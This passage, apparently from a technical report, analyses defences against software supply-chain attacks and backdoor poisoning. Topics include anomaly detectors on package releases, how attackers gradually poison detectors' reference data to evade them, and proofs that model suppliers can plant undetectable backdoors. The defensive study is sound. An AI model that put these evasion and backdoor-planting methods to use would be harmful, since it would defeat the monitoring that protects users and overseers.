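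Some later attacks did not rely on installation scripts. In July, Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of the AsyncAPI project's npm packages in which the malicious code ran when a program imported the package. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the code stole credentials whenever Python started. Someone watching only the installation scripts could have missed both attacks, though *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the two November releases were again only about half an hour apart.

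### Turning a release into a score

To score package releases, model files or build jobs, a defender must first choose what to measure. For a release, this might be the number of new network addresses in the code, the size of any change to the installation script, the hours since the last release, and the number of new files containing instructions for AI tools. The detector can learn the normal pattern from earlier releases of the project or from many similar projects, and the defender holds back any new release with a high score until someone reviews it.

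The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, suits such mixed measurements. It divides the data with random cuts and counts how many it takes to separate each item from all the others. An unusual item tends to need few cuts because it has no close neighbours.

Suppose five releases of a package added 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 kilobytes of code. The algorithm picks a random point between 1 and 100 and divides the releases there. In 96 cases out of 99, the point lies between 4 and 100, so the first cut isolates the largest release. The algorithm then keeps dividing the other four. On average, it takes 1.03 cuts to isolate the 100-kilobyte release and 3.49 to isolate the 3-kilobyte release.

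With several measurements, the algorithm also chooses at random which one to cut. Each complete set of cuts is called a tree, and a forest often has 100 trees, each built from a random sample of up to 256 items. The anomaly score of an item x is

s(x) = 2^(−h̄(x)/c(n))

where h̄(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and n is the number of items in each sample. The scaling factor is

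c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

which is the average number of cuts for n items in a randomly built tree. For five items it is 2.57, so the 100-kilobyte release scores 2^(−1.03/2.57) = 0.76 and the 3-kilobyte release 0.39. Scores near 1 are suspicious, and scores well below 0.5 are normal.

Each cut depends only on the range of one measurement, so the units don't matter. A file size in bytes can't outweigh a count of network addresses, as it could in a method based on distances.

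Attackers can make malicious versions harder to detect by publishing several similar ones. If three releases had added 100, 101 and 102 kilobytes, the algorithm would still separate the group quickly but need further cuts to isolate each release. The middle one would score only 0.52, compared with 0.47 for the 3-kilobyte release. This matters for Miasma, which published three versions of most of the Red Hat packages.

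Fitting the forest only to older, trusted releases avoids this problem but creates another. If the forest has learned from releases of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilobytes, all its cuts lie between 1 and 4. A new release of 100 kilobytes falls on the same side of every cut as the 4-kilobyte one, so it gets the same score, 0.56. If no earlier release had an installation script, the forest can't cut on that measurement, so adding a script would not raise the score. A defender can include the new release when fitting the forest, learn from many projects with a wider range of values, or add a simple rule that flags anything a project has never done before.

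Build jobs can be monitored in much the same way. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports on an industry meeting where participants discussed automatically comparing each build with earlier ones. They expected that experienced developers would still have to judge the differences, and that a project would have to store a lot of build data.

Build instructions can also be checked for known weaknesses, such as excessive permissions or a missing integrity check, without learning what normal instructions look like. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners that do this on 2,722 sets of build instructions. Such scanners can find a weakness before an attacker uses it, while an anomaly detector can only react to what the attacker does. The scanners differed greatly in the weaknesses they covered, so a clean result from one is limited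 reassurance.

### Tests on real malware

Anomalicious, a detector that Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2021, flags suspicious commits using only the commit log and information about the repository. It applies rules to several warning signs, including changes to sensitive files, changes of an unusual size or kind, and authors with little standing in the project. In a test on 15 repositories that had contained malware, it found 53% of the malicious commits. In most of the repositories it flagged fewer than 1% of all commits, which is close to the false positive rate because nearly all commits are harmless.

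A detector that catches about half of the attacks with so few alarms could be useful, although 15 repositories are too few for a precise estimate. Anomalicious might also have had mixed success with the durabletask commit. The commit added unusual files that start a script, but it came from an existing contributor's account, so a check on the author's standing might have found nothing wrong.

Package detectors can also learn from labelled malware, which is much easier to obtain than examples of poisoned models. *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (2024) trained classifiers on eight measurements of each package's description, files, code and text. The dataset contained 5,193 harmless packages and 138 malicious ones, and the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94. These classifiers were supervised, so the result doesn't show how well an isolation forest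 would do on the same measurements.

Malware is also much rarer in a live registry. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) ran another largely supervised system, Amalfi, on all 96,287 package versions published in one week and found 95 previously unknown malicious versions. That is about one in 1,000, compared with one in 39 in the PyPI collection. A false positive rate of 1% would produce 52 false alarms on the PyPI collection but about 960 in that week of npm releases.

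Amalfi reduces false alarms by trying to rebuild each suspicious package from its public source code. If the result matches the published package, the package is probably harmless. This check would help little if the attacker had also changed the source code, as in the June attack on durabletask.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Cryptographic checks have a narrower scope than anomaly detectors, but their results are nearly certain. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. If the bank recorded the hash of a model last month, it can verify that today's copy is the same. A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular private key approved a file with that hash. A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made, including the source code and the build job that produced it.

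None of these checks shows that the file was safe when somebody signed it. Red Hat's own build system produced and published the malicious packages, so their provenance records were authentic. The software company Cloudsmith said that standard scanners could not distinguish these releases from routine updates, according to ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*. Similarly, the signature on a model's weights is valid even if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

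Provenance would have been more useful against the first durabletask attack, in which no build job on GitHub matched the releases on PyPI. A rule that accepted only releases with a matching build record would have blocked them without scoring how unusual they were. The same rule would have accepted the Red Hat packages, but an anomaly detector could have flagged their new installation script.

A developer who accepts only a version with a known hash won't receive a malicious update automatically, though this also delays security fixes. But searching for the hashes of known malware works badly against the Miasma worm, which encrypts its code differently for each infection. Microsoft lists six copies of the worm's script from six Red Hat packages, and each has a different hash.

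### Anomaly detection in official guidance

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and several foreign partners published joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it particularly to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift (gradual changes in the data a system receives).

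NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends anomaly detection to remove suspicious examples before training. It also recommends using reliable sources, recording where data came from, checking hashes when storing or moving data, and signing approved changes, along with access controls, encryption and regular risk assessments. This division of work is sensible because hashes and signatures can show whether a file has changed, which leaves the detector to look for problems that were there from the start. However, the guidance is mainly about data, so a bank that followed it would still need separate checks on its packages and build jobs.

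### Are attacks on models rare, or just hard to see?

In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, an August 2026 Help Net Security interview, Jaushin Lee argues that most current incidents affect developers' everyday work and public package registries, and that manipulated model weights are still mainly a subject for research and conference demonstrations. He gives no incident counts. Lee is chief executive of Zentera Systems, which sells software for dividing company networks into isolated parts, and he recommends this kind of isolation as the best use of a limited budget.

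The cases in this section give his claim some support. In the Miasma, AsyncAPI and agent-framework cases, the attackers altered packages or source code, and few attacks on models have been documented outside research. Even the malicious models that ReversingLabs found relied on code in their files, not on altered weights.

However, known incidents are a biased sample. Malicious packages start unexpected programs and create public repositories, and many security companies search for them, while a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests for years. Suppose victims discovered 90 of 100 package attacks but only one of 20 attacks on weights. The ratio of known attacks would be 90 to one, although the true ratio was five to one. So Lee's claim is better evidence about which attacks people discover than about which ones happen, and he himself warns that attacks on weights may not remain theoretical.

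He also describes a newer package attack that exploits AI programming assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers register the invented names and publish malware under them. A detector that compares each release with the project's history can't score these packages, because they have no history. A simple rule that holds back very new packages would probably work better.

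An attack on packages may also lead to an attack on a model. Miasma collected passwords for cloud services, where companies often store their models, and a thief with the right password could replace a model's weights. If its passwords are stolen this way, the bank should check its stored weights against a hash that it recorded earlier and kept where the attacker couldn't reach it.

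## Reference data, thresholds and false alarms

A detector for package releases learns from a project's earlier releases, and one for letters learns from earlier letters. If an attacker supplied some of those earlier examples, the detector will treat part of the attack as normal. Even when the reference data are clean, the threshold affects how many attacks get through and how many harmless items people have to check or throw away.

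### How contamination moves the normal pattern

Suppose the bank measures some property of each letter, and honest letters average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The detector estimates both numbers from past letters and flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average, so its threshold should be 3. A fraudster's letters all measure 10. The table shows how the threshold changes when the past letters include some of the fraudster's.

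| Share of fraudulent letters | Average | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.41 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.39 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.15 | 10.4 |

At 10% contamination, the detector accepts all of the fraudster's letters, mainly because the larger standard deviation raises the threshold. If the bank instead used robust estimates, such as the median and a suitably scaled median absolute deviation, the same contamination would raise the threshold only to about 3.6.

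Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied this idea in *Antidote* to a PCA detector of abnormal traffic on a large computer network. The detector flags measurements that leave a large remainder outside the main directions. In their scenario, an attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route. During the detector's training week, he adds traffic to that route, mainly when it is already busy. This increases the variance along the route until PCA treats it as one of the normal directions, so the later flood leaves only a small remainder.

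They tested this on data from Abilene, the backbone of a US research network. The most powerful attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which few real attackers would know. By raising average traffic by 10%, this attacker increased the share of floods that the detector missed tenfold, to 38%. Making the detector miss 90% of floods required about 30% more traffic, which the network's operators would probably have noticed. In earlier experiments on the same network, an attacker who could measure only one link raised the share missed from 4% to 24%, also with about 10% more traffic.

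Rubinstein and colleagues' detector chooses its directions by median absolute deviation. It also sets its threshold differently from the original detector, which assumed that the remainders roughly followed a normal distribution. Extreme values were in fact much more common than that, so the new detector assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for them, and fits it using the median and the median absolute deviation. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and that it did about as well as ordinary PCA when nobody was attacking.

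### Detectors that keep retraining

The Abilene data changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week. Operators therefore retrained such detectors regularly, for instance every week, which gives a patient attacker an opportunity to poison the training data gradually.

Rubinstein and colleagues call this the "Boiling Frog" attack. The attacker adds a little traffic in the first week and slightly more in each later week. Before training each new detector, the operator removes the traffic that the current one flags, but any added traffic it misses becomes part of the new detector's normal pattern. In simulations, this attack eventually hid as many floods as the one-week version and needed far less extra traffic. Apart from the attack, the simulated traffic did not change from week to week, which should have made detection easier.

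In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple detector by sending it chosen items. The detector computes the centre of its n reference items and flags any new item more than a distance r from it. It adds each accepted item to the reference data, usually discards an old one, and recomputes the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular item that is currently outside this radius. The best strategy is to keep sending items just inside the boundary, in the direction of that target.

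Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii, and i the number of new items. There are three cases:

- If the detector never discards anything and the attacker sends every new item, D is at most ln(1 + i/n).
- If it discards an old item for each new one and the attacker sends every new item, D = i/n.
- If it discards old items but only a share ν of the new ones come from the attacker, the expected value of D never exceeds ν/(1 − ν).

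With 1,000 reference items, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 malicious items if the detector keeps everything, but only 3,000 if it discards old items. Keeping everything is safer but makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes. If legitimate items also arrive, an attacker must send at least 75% of the new items to move the centre that far on average.

The limit exists because harmless items pull the centre back. A malicious item lies one radius ahead of the current centre and moves it forward by 1/n of a radius. Harmless items are on average still at the original centre, so each moves it back by D/n. The two effects balance when

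ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D,

which gives D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 5% of the items can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one who sends 20% can move it by 0.25. Patience makes little difference after a while. With a 5% share, the centre has covered about 61% of the possible distance after n new items and 94% after 3n.

This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all the harmless items. As the centre moves, some of them will fall outside the radius, and the detector will stop learning from them just when it needs them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts rejecting more than a share α of harmless items, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier version. The limit then becomes

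(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For a 5% share and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. A rise in false alarms can therefore be a sign of tampering, but someone has to check at least a sample of the alarms to notice it.

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on real web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack on web servers. Their formula predicted that an attacker would need to send 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For the attack that needed the largest share, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%, so the formula was accurate. Reaching such shares on a busy website would take a lot of traffic. But even the most distant of these attacks lay only 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and an attack that started closer would need a smaller share.

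The formula applies only to detectors that measure distance from a centre. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, derives estimates of the smallest number of poisoned examples that an unknown attack would need against the local outlier factor and two other methods. A defender can use these estimates to judge in advance whether a detector is robust enough to be useful.

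### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

The effect of contamination depends heavily on the detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on about 450,000 readings from a water-treatment testbed, 12% of them recorded during attacks. Each detector learned from supposedly normal readings, which the researchers contaminated in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack readings, by adding the attack readings closest to the normal average, or by adding small random errors to some of the normal readings. The number of readings added or altered was between 1% and 10% of the number in the clean training data.

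The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its largest loss under any kind and amount of contamination.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angles to neighbouring readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
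| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram of each measurement | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Most of the detectors that did best on clean training data lost the most when it was poisoned. Adding 1% of random attack readings reduced the local outlier factor's score from 0.88 to about 0.40 and the sequence autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. The local outlier factor scores a reading by its nearest neighbours, so a few planted attack readings can make later attacks of the same kind look normal. A histogram or an isolation forest depends more on the data as a whole and is more stable, but the isolation forest missed 42% of the attack readings even with clean training data.

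The attack readings closest to the average did less harm in small amounts, but at 10% they severely affected some of the neighbour-based detectors. The random errors had little effect, but they were only 15% of each measurement's standard deviation, and a faulty or manipulated sensor could be wrong by much more.

PCA's good result does not contradict *Antidote*, because Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attacks that nobody had designed to mislead a detector, while Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker exploited the way PCA works. The results for neighbour-based detectors may be too pessimistic. Ozbek's team divided the readings for these detectors at random, so a planted reading and a test reading could come from almost the same moment of the same attack.

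Functional attribution, the method that compares how losses respond to changes in a model's weights, seems to tolerate a little contamination in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues found that detection gradually worsened as they contaminated up to 5% of the set. The decline was probably gradual because the method averages an input's correlations with the trusted examples. If a triggered input has a correlation of 0 with clean examples and 0.9 with triggered ones, and 5% of the trusted set contains the trigger, the average rises only to 0.045. A method that used only the most similar trusted example would give the input a score of 0.9.

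Clean reference data do not help if the attacker trains the detector. *BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) describes how an outside company hired to train an image anomaly detector could put a backdoor in it, so that the detector classifies abnormal images containing a trigger as normal.

### How many alarms are real

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a developer screens 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned, with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 9,998 harmless ones, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. Checking all the flagged documents would take about 340 hours at two minutes each.

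The developer might prefer to delete everything the detector flags. This would remove about 1% of the text and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expected this could plant 2,500 documents. About 250 would remain, enough to plant a backdoor in those experiments. To leave no more than 100, the detector would have to catch 96%. Whether catching 90% is good enough therefore depends partly on how easily the attacker can produce more documents.

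A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If the scores of poisoned and harmless documents both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.995. That is better than most of the results in earlier sections, but 98% of its alarms are false. This is because the collection has about 4,000 harmless documents for each poisoned one, and AUROC does not depend on how rare the poison is. The developer could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were right, but the detector would then catch only about 47% of the poison and miss 132 of the 250 poisoned documents.

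Kloft and Laskov used a stricter measure, which covers only false positive rates below 1% and is rescaled so that a perfect detector still scores 1. Their simplest detector scored 0.913 when it counted single bytes in each web request and 0.987 when it counted three-byte sequences. This measure is more useful to someone who can't tolerate many false alarms, although in the example even a 1% rate is too high for anyone who wants to read the flagged documents.

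The problem with F1 scores is that they depend on how common attacks are in the test. On the water-treatment data, PCA's figures imply that almost 99% of its alarms were right, with a false positive rate of about 0.14%. If one reading in 10,000 came from an attack, instead of about one in eight, only about 5% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

Alarms can be worth checking even when most of them are false. If checking a letter costs the bank £5 and missing a fraud costs £5,000, a check pays for itself whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.1%. An alarm that is right 2% of the time is well above that threshold, but it would be much less useful if it automatically blocked a customer's payment.

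### Setting a threshold without known attacks

A defender with a trusted set can choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share of it. The items used to set the threshold should not be ones the detector learned from, because detectors often give familiar items lower scores. The defender also needs enough of these items. If none of the bank's 2,000 trusted letters scores above a threshold, the actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million letters.

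To set a very low false positive rate from a small trusted set, the defender has to assume something about the shape of the score distribution. For example, STRIP assumes that the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, this assumption puts the threshold about 4.6 median absolute deviations from the median. If the scores actually follow a Laplace distribution, about 2.1% of clean images fall beyond that threshold, 21 times as many as intended, and the threshold should be about 9.0 median absolute deviations from the median. A small trusted set contains too few extreme scores to reveal such errors easily.

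The bank could instead set the number of alarms according to how many its staff can check. For example, it could review the 200 most unusual letters each day, whatever their scores. This keeps the workload constant, but an attacker could send 200 nonsense letters to push a fraudulent one out of the top 200. Without a daily limit, the same trick produces a flood of alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send junk to cause such a flood, hoping that the operator will turn the detector off.

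### Tests that bring labels back in

The choices above use no examples of attacks, but published tests often do. Ozbek and colleagues trained their detectors only on supposedly normal readings, but set every threshold on separate readings labelled as normal or as part of an attack. They also tried 426 versions of the ordinary autoencoder and 216 of the sequence autoencoder, and chose the final versions partly by how well they withstood one of the kinds of contamination used in the test. They left a twelfth detector out of the main comparison because it tended to rank attacks as less suspicious than normal readings. A plant operator without labelled attacks could not have made these choices in the same way and might have installed the twelfth detector.

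This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it probably overestimates how well they would work for such an operator. One reason is that the best-scoring setting may have been partly lucky. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on 20 known attacks, and each setting has a 50% chance of catching any given attack. If the results are independent, the best setting will typically appear to catch about 14 of the 20. Testing the chosen setting on new data removes this bias, and Ozbek and colleagues did use separate test data.

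A separate test set does not help a defender who does not know what kind of attack to expect. Kloft and Laskov dealt with this by excluding from the final test every kind of attack they had used to choose settings. A stricter approach would be to fix every setting using only harmless data and then try the attacks. A defender who has a few examples of attacks should use them. Keenan and colleagues suggest lowering an input's score if it resembles known anomalies. This makes the method partly supervised, so a fair comparison would give the same examples to every detector.

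*SoK*, a 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and computer security conferences (not the federated-learning benchmark of the same name), found other widespread weaknesses in testing. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on the very small images in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes. Most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers and attacks that changed the labels. Clean-label attacks were rare, and researchers almost never tested defences against an adaptive attacker.

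The review also includes more than 3,000 new experiments on existing defences, using MNIST, ImageNet-1K and a third dataset. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack, and good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

Screening data before training has received little attention. Nearly 60% of the defences examine or repair a finished model, and about a third change the training itself. Fewer than 5% work only before training or combine several stages. According to *SoK*, papers also report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. Most defenders are usually in this situation, where every alarm is false.

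### What wrong removals cost

Losing 1% of a large text collection does little harm if the losses are spread evenly, but a detector that looks for unusual items will probably remove more of some kinds of text than others. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 5,000 in Welsh, and the detector wrongly flags half of them because its reference model predicts Welsh poorly. The overall false positive rate could still be 1% if the rate for the other documents were about 0.75%. Someone who saw only the overall rate could not tell that the model had lost half of its Welsh training data.

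Such losses occurred in experiments described in earlier sections. One filter for federated learning rejected up to 92% of the honest submissions that the model fitted worst, Severi and colleagues' filter removed rare legitimate network traffic, and SAGE removed many more clean images when its verified examples did not cover the classes evenly. None of these experiments measured losses by language, dialect or social group, so they don't show how large such losses would be when screening training text.

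Robust statistics can make the problem worse. In this section's first example, the 10% of letters that measured 10 came from a fraudster, but they could just as well have come from Welsh-speaking customers. The ordinary threshold of 10.4 would have accepted those customers' letters, while the robust threshold of 3.6 would have flagged all of them. A method that limits a minority's influence on the threshold tends to do so whether the minority is malicious or honest, and the two can't be told apart from the measurements alone.

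A developer can reduce uneven losses by setting a separate threshold for each language, so that each loses about 1% of its documents. But small groups provide few trusted examples. With 200 trusted documents in Welsh, a threshold of 1% depends on the two most unusual ones. Separate thresholds also give an attacker more influence if each language has its own detector. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 honest letters, 100 of them in Welsh, and a fraudster sends 20 more in Welsh. His letters make up 0.2% of the total but 17% of those in Welsh. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, he could move the centre of a detector for all letters by only 0.002 radii, but he could move the centre of a detector for Welsh letters by 0.2 radii.

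Before deleting anything, a developer can count the flagged documents by language, source and topic. If one group would lose far more than the rest, somebody who knows the language or subject should read a sample. The group may be harmless, or it may contain the attack, since an attacker might well put all the poison in one place. The developer could also train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, then compare their performance in each language. This requires a second training run and can reveal a loss only in languages that have a test.

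## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A fraudster's letters and those of Welsh-speaking customers can have identical measurements, in which case no threshold will separate them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

### Triggers that are also natural features

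Deer are the only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes with antlers. A network trained on these photographs learns the association, and researchers have found that adding antlers to pictures of other things makes the network more likely to classify them as deer. The antlers work as a trigger although nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues give a similar example from ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the picture "tennis ball".

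They also planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained classifier then tended to label pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat. A real dataset could contain many cats in hats, though it would be unusual.

A detector cannot tell poisoned images from clean ones when their pixels are identical. Suppose two copies of CIFAR-10 match in every pixel, but the deer in the first had antlers when they were photographed, while an attacker added the antlers in the second. A detector has to give both copies the same scores. If it flags 80% of the antlered deer, it catches 80% of the poison in the second copy and raises false alarms on 80% of the same pictures in the first. A better score would not help, because the copies differ only in how the antlers got there.

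Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, not a formal theorem. The claim also applies only to a defender who has nothing but the data. Someone who had the original photographs could easily find the added antlers. Many triggers also don't look natural. A brown pixel in the same place on 250 cars is suspicious to anyone who makes the reasonable assumption that real objects rarely produce such a pattern.

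Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about what makes tampering unusual, and an attacker can try to violate it. The table lists four such assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues identify in earlier defences.

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's representations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | The attacker designs the poison to remove the separation |
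| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a large but ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | The poison has correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Voting by models trained on separate parts of the data | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

Subliminal learning violates the first kind of assumption in text, since the teacher's number sequences have no clean majority to stand out from.

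### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they connect to the success of the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains antlers. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. (The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label.) The strength of the feature is then

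s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the effect of one more such example. Their assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

Suppose an attacker adds letters with an odd phrase to the bank's training data, all labelled "approve". For simplicity, let the model's output be the probability of approval. With 20 such letters, a new letter containing the phrase has a 15% chance of approval, and with 40 it has an 85% chance. Each of the 20 additional letters adds 3.5 percentage points. Adding 20 more letters containing the word "account" might change the chance of approval for a new letter containing that word by only a fraction of a point.

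A successful backdoor must be a strong feature at some number of poisoned examples, because the trigger does nothing without them and works well with all of them. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger instead, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker backdoor first.

Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a very large number of models on random parts of the dataset. They trained 100,000 for each experiment, usually on half of CIFAR-10.
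2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' output on it from which other images were in the training set. The weights in the formula estimate how much each image influences the result.
3. Search for a group of images that strongly support one another's labels. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes.
4. Remove the images that appear in these groups most often, usually the top 10%, and retrain.

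Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the best possible group is exactly the set of poisoned images. Finding that group takes far too long, so they use an approximate search that the proof does not cover.

The approximate search still worked well. Across eight attacks, the undefended networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Filtering raised this to between 83% and 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six of the attacks, but reached only 71% against one of the other two.

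The assumption failed in one experiment because the training data contained so many poisoned images that a random half was enough to teach the backdoor fully. Further poisoned images had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers checked the assumption, this attack had an AUROC of 0.609, compared with at least 0.97 for the other seven. Training on random samples of 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. But the check used the true list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have.

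A clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because adding one more picture of it can considerably improve accuracy on that breed. A defender who ran the detector on clean data might well delete such pictures.

### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

Stronger assumptions about the data do not help if the supplier of a model can hide a backdoor mathematically. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

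They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest company would have produced. Let h be the honest model and h̃ the backdoored one. For every efficient test A, the difference

| Pr[A(h) = "backdoored"] − Pr[A(h̃) = "backdoored"] |

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. An anomaly score that the bank could compute efficiently would therefore have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5, even if the bank had many honest models for comparison.

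Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. They differ in what the defender can see.

**The defender can only query the model.** If one-way functions exist, a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the backdoor's mechanism, which the proof does not guarantee to hide, but would still be unable to find a trigger.

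**The defender sees everything.** The result is much narrower when the defender has the weights, the network's design and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a method that chooses the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are also the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy, since anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can then trigger it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Both networks are far simpler than a language model.

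Neither result concerns data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, because spectral methods have found them. They leave open whether a fully hidden backdoor would survive further training. A backdoor hidden only from queries can survive it, because they prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient descent, the usual way of training, does not change it.

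The bank may still be able to disable a backdoor that it cannot detect. It could run the model on many slightly altered copies of each application and average the answers. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a supplier who knows their size can design the backdoor to withstand them. The bank could also choose the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier used them correctly. Producing such a proof currently takes much more computation than the training itself, and the approach doesn't suit a bank that relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

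### A game between attacker and defender

A run-time monitor has an advantage over someone who inspects a model in advance, because it eventually receives the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues of ARC ask when this is enough. They define a game for a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
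2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

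The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, x\*. Otherwise, they could choose an f with one exception, at x\*, and create f\* by moving the exception to another input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input that was not the exception, and could do no better than guess.

### Defence by learning

With unlimited computing time, the answer depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible it is. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For instance, a rule that approves all refunds below some limit has a VC dimension of 1. One refund can be above or below the limit, but no limit approves the larger of two refunds and rejects the smaller. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

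max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor.

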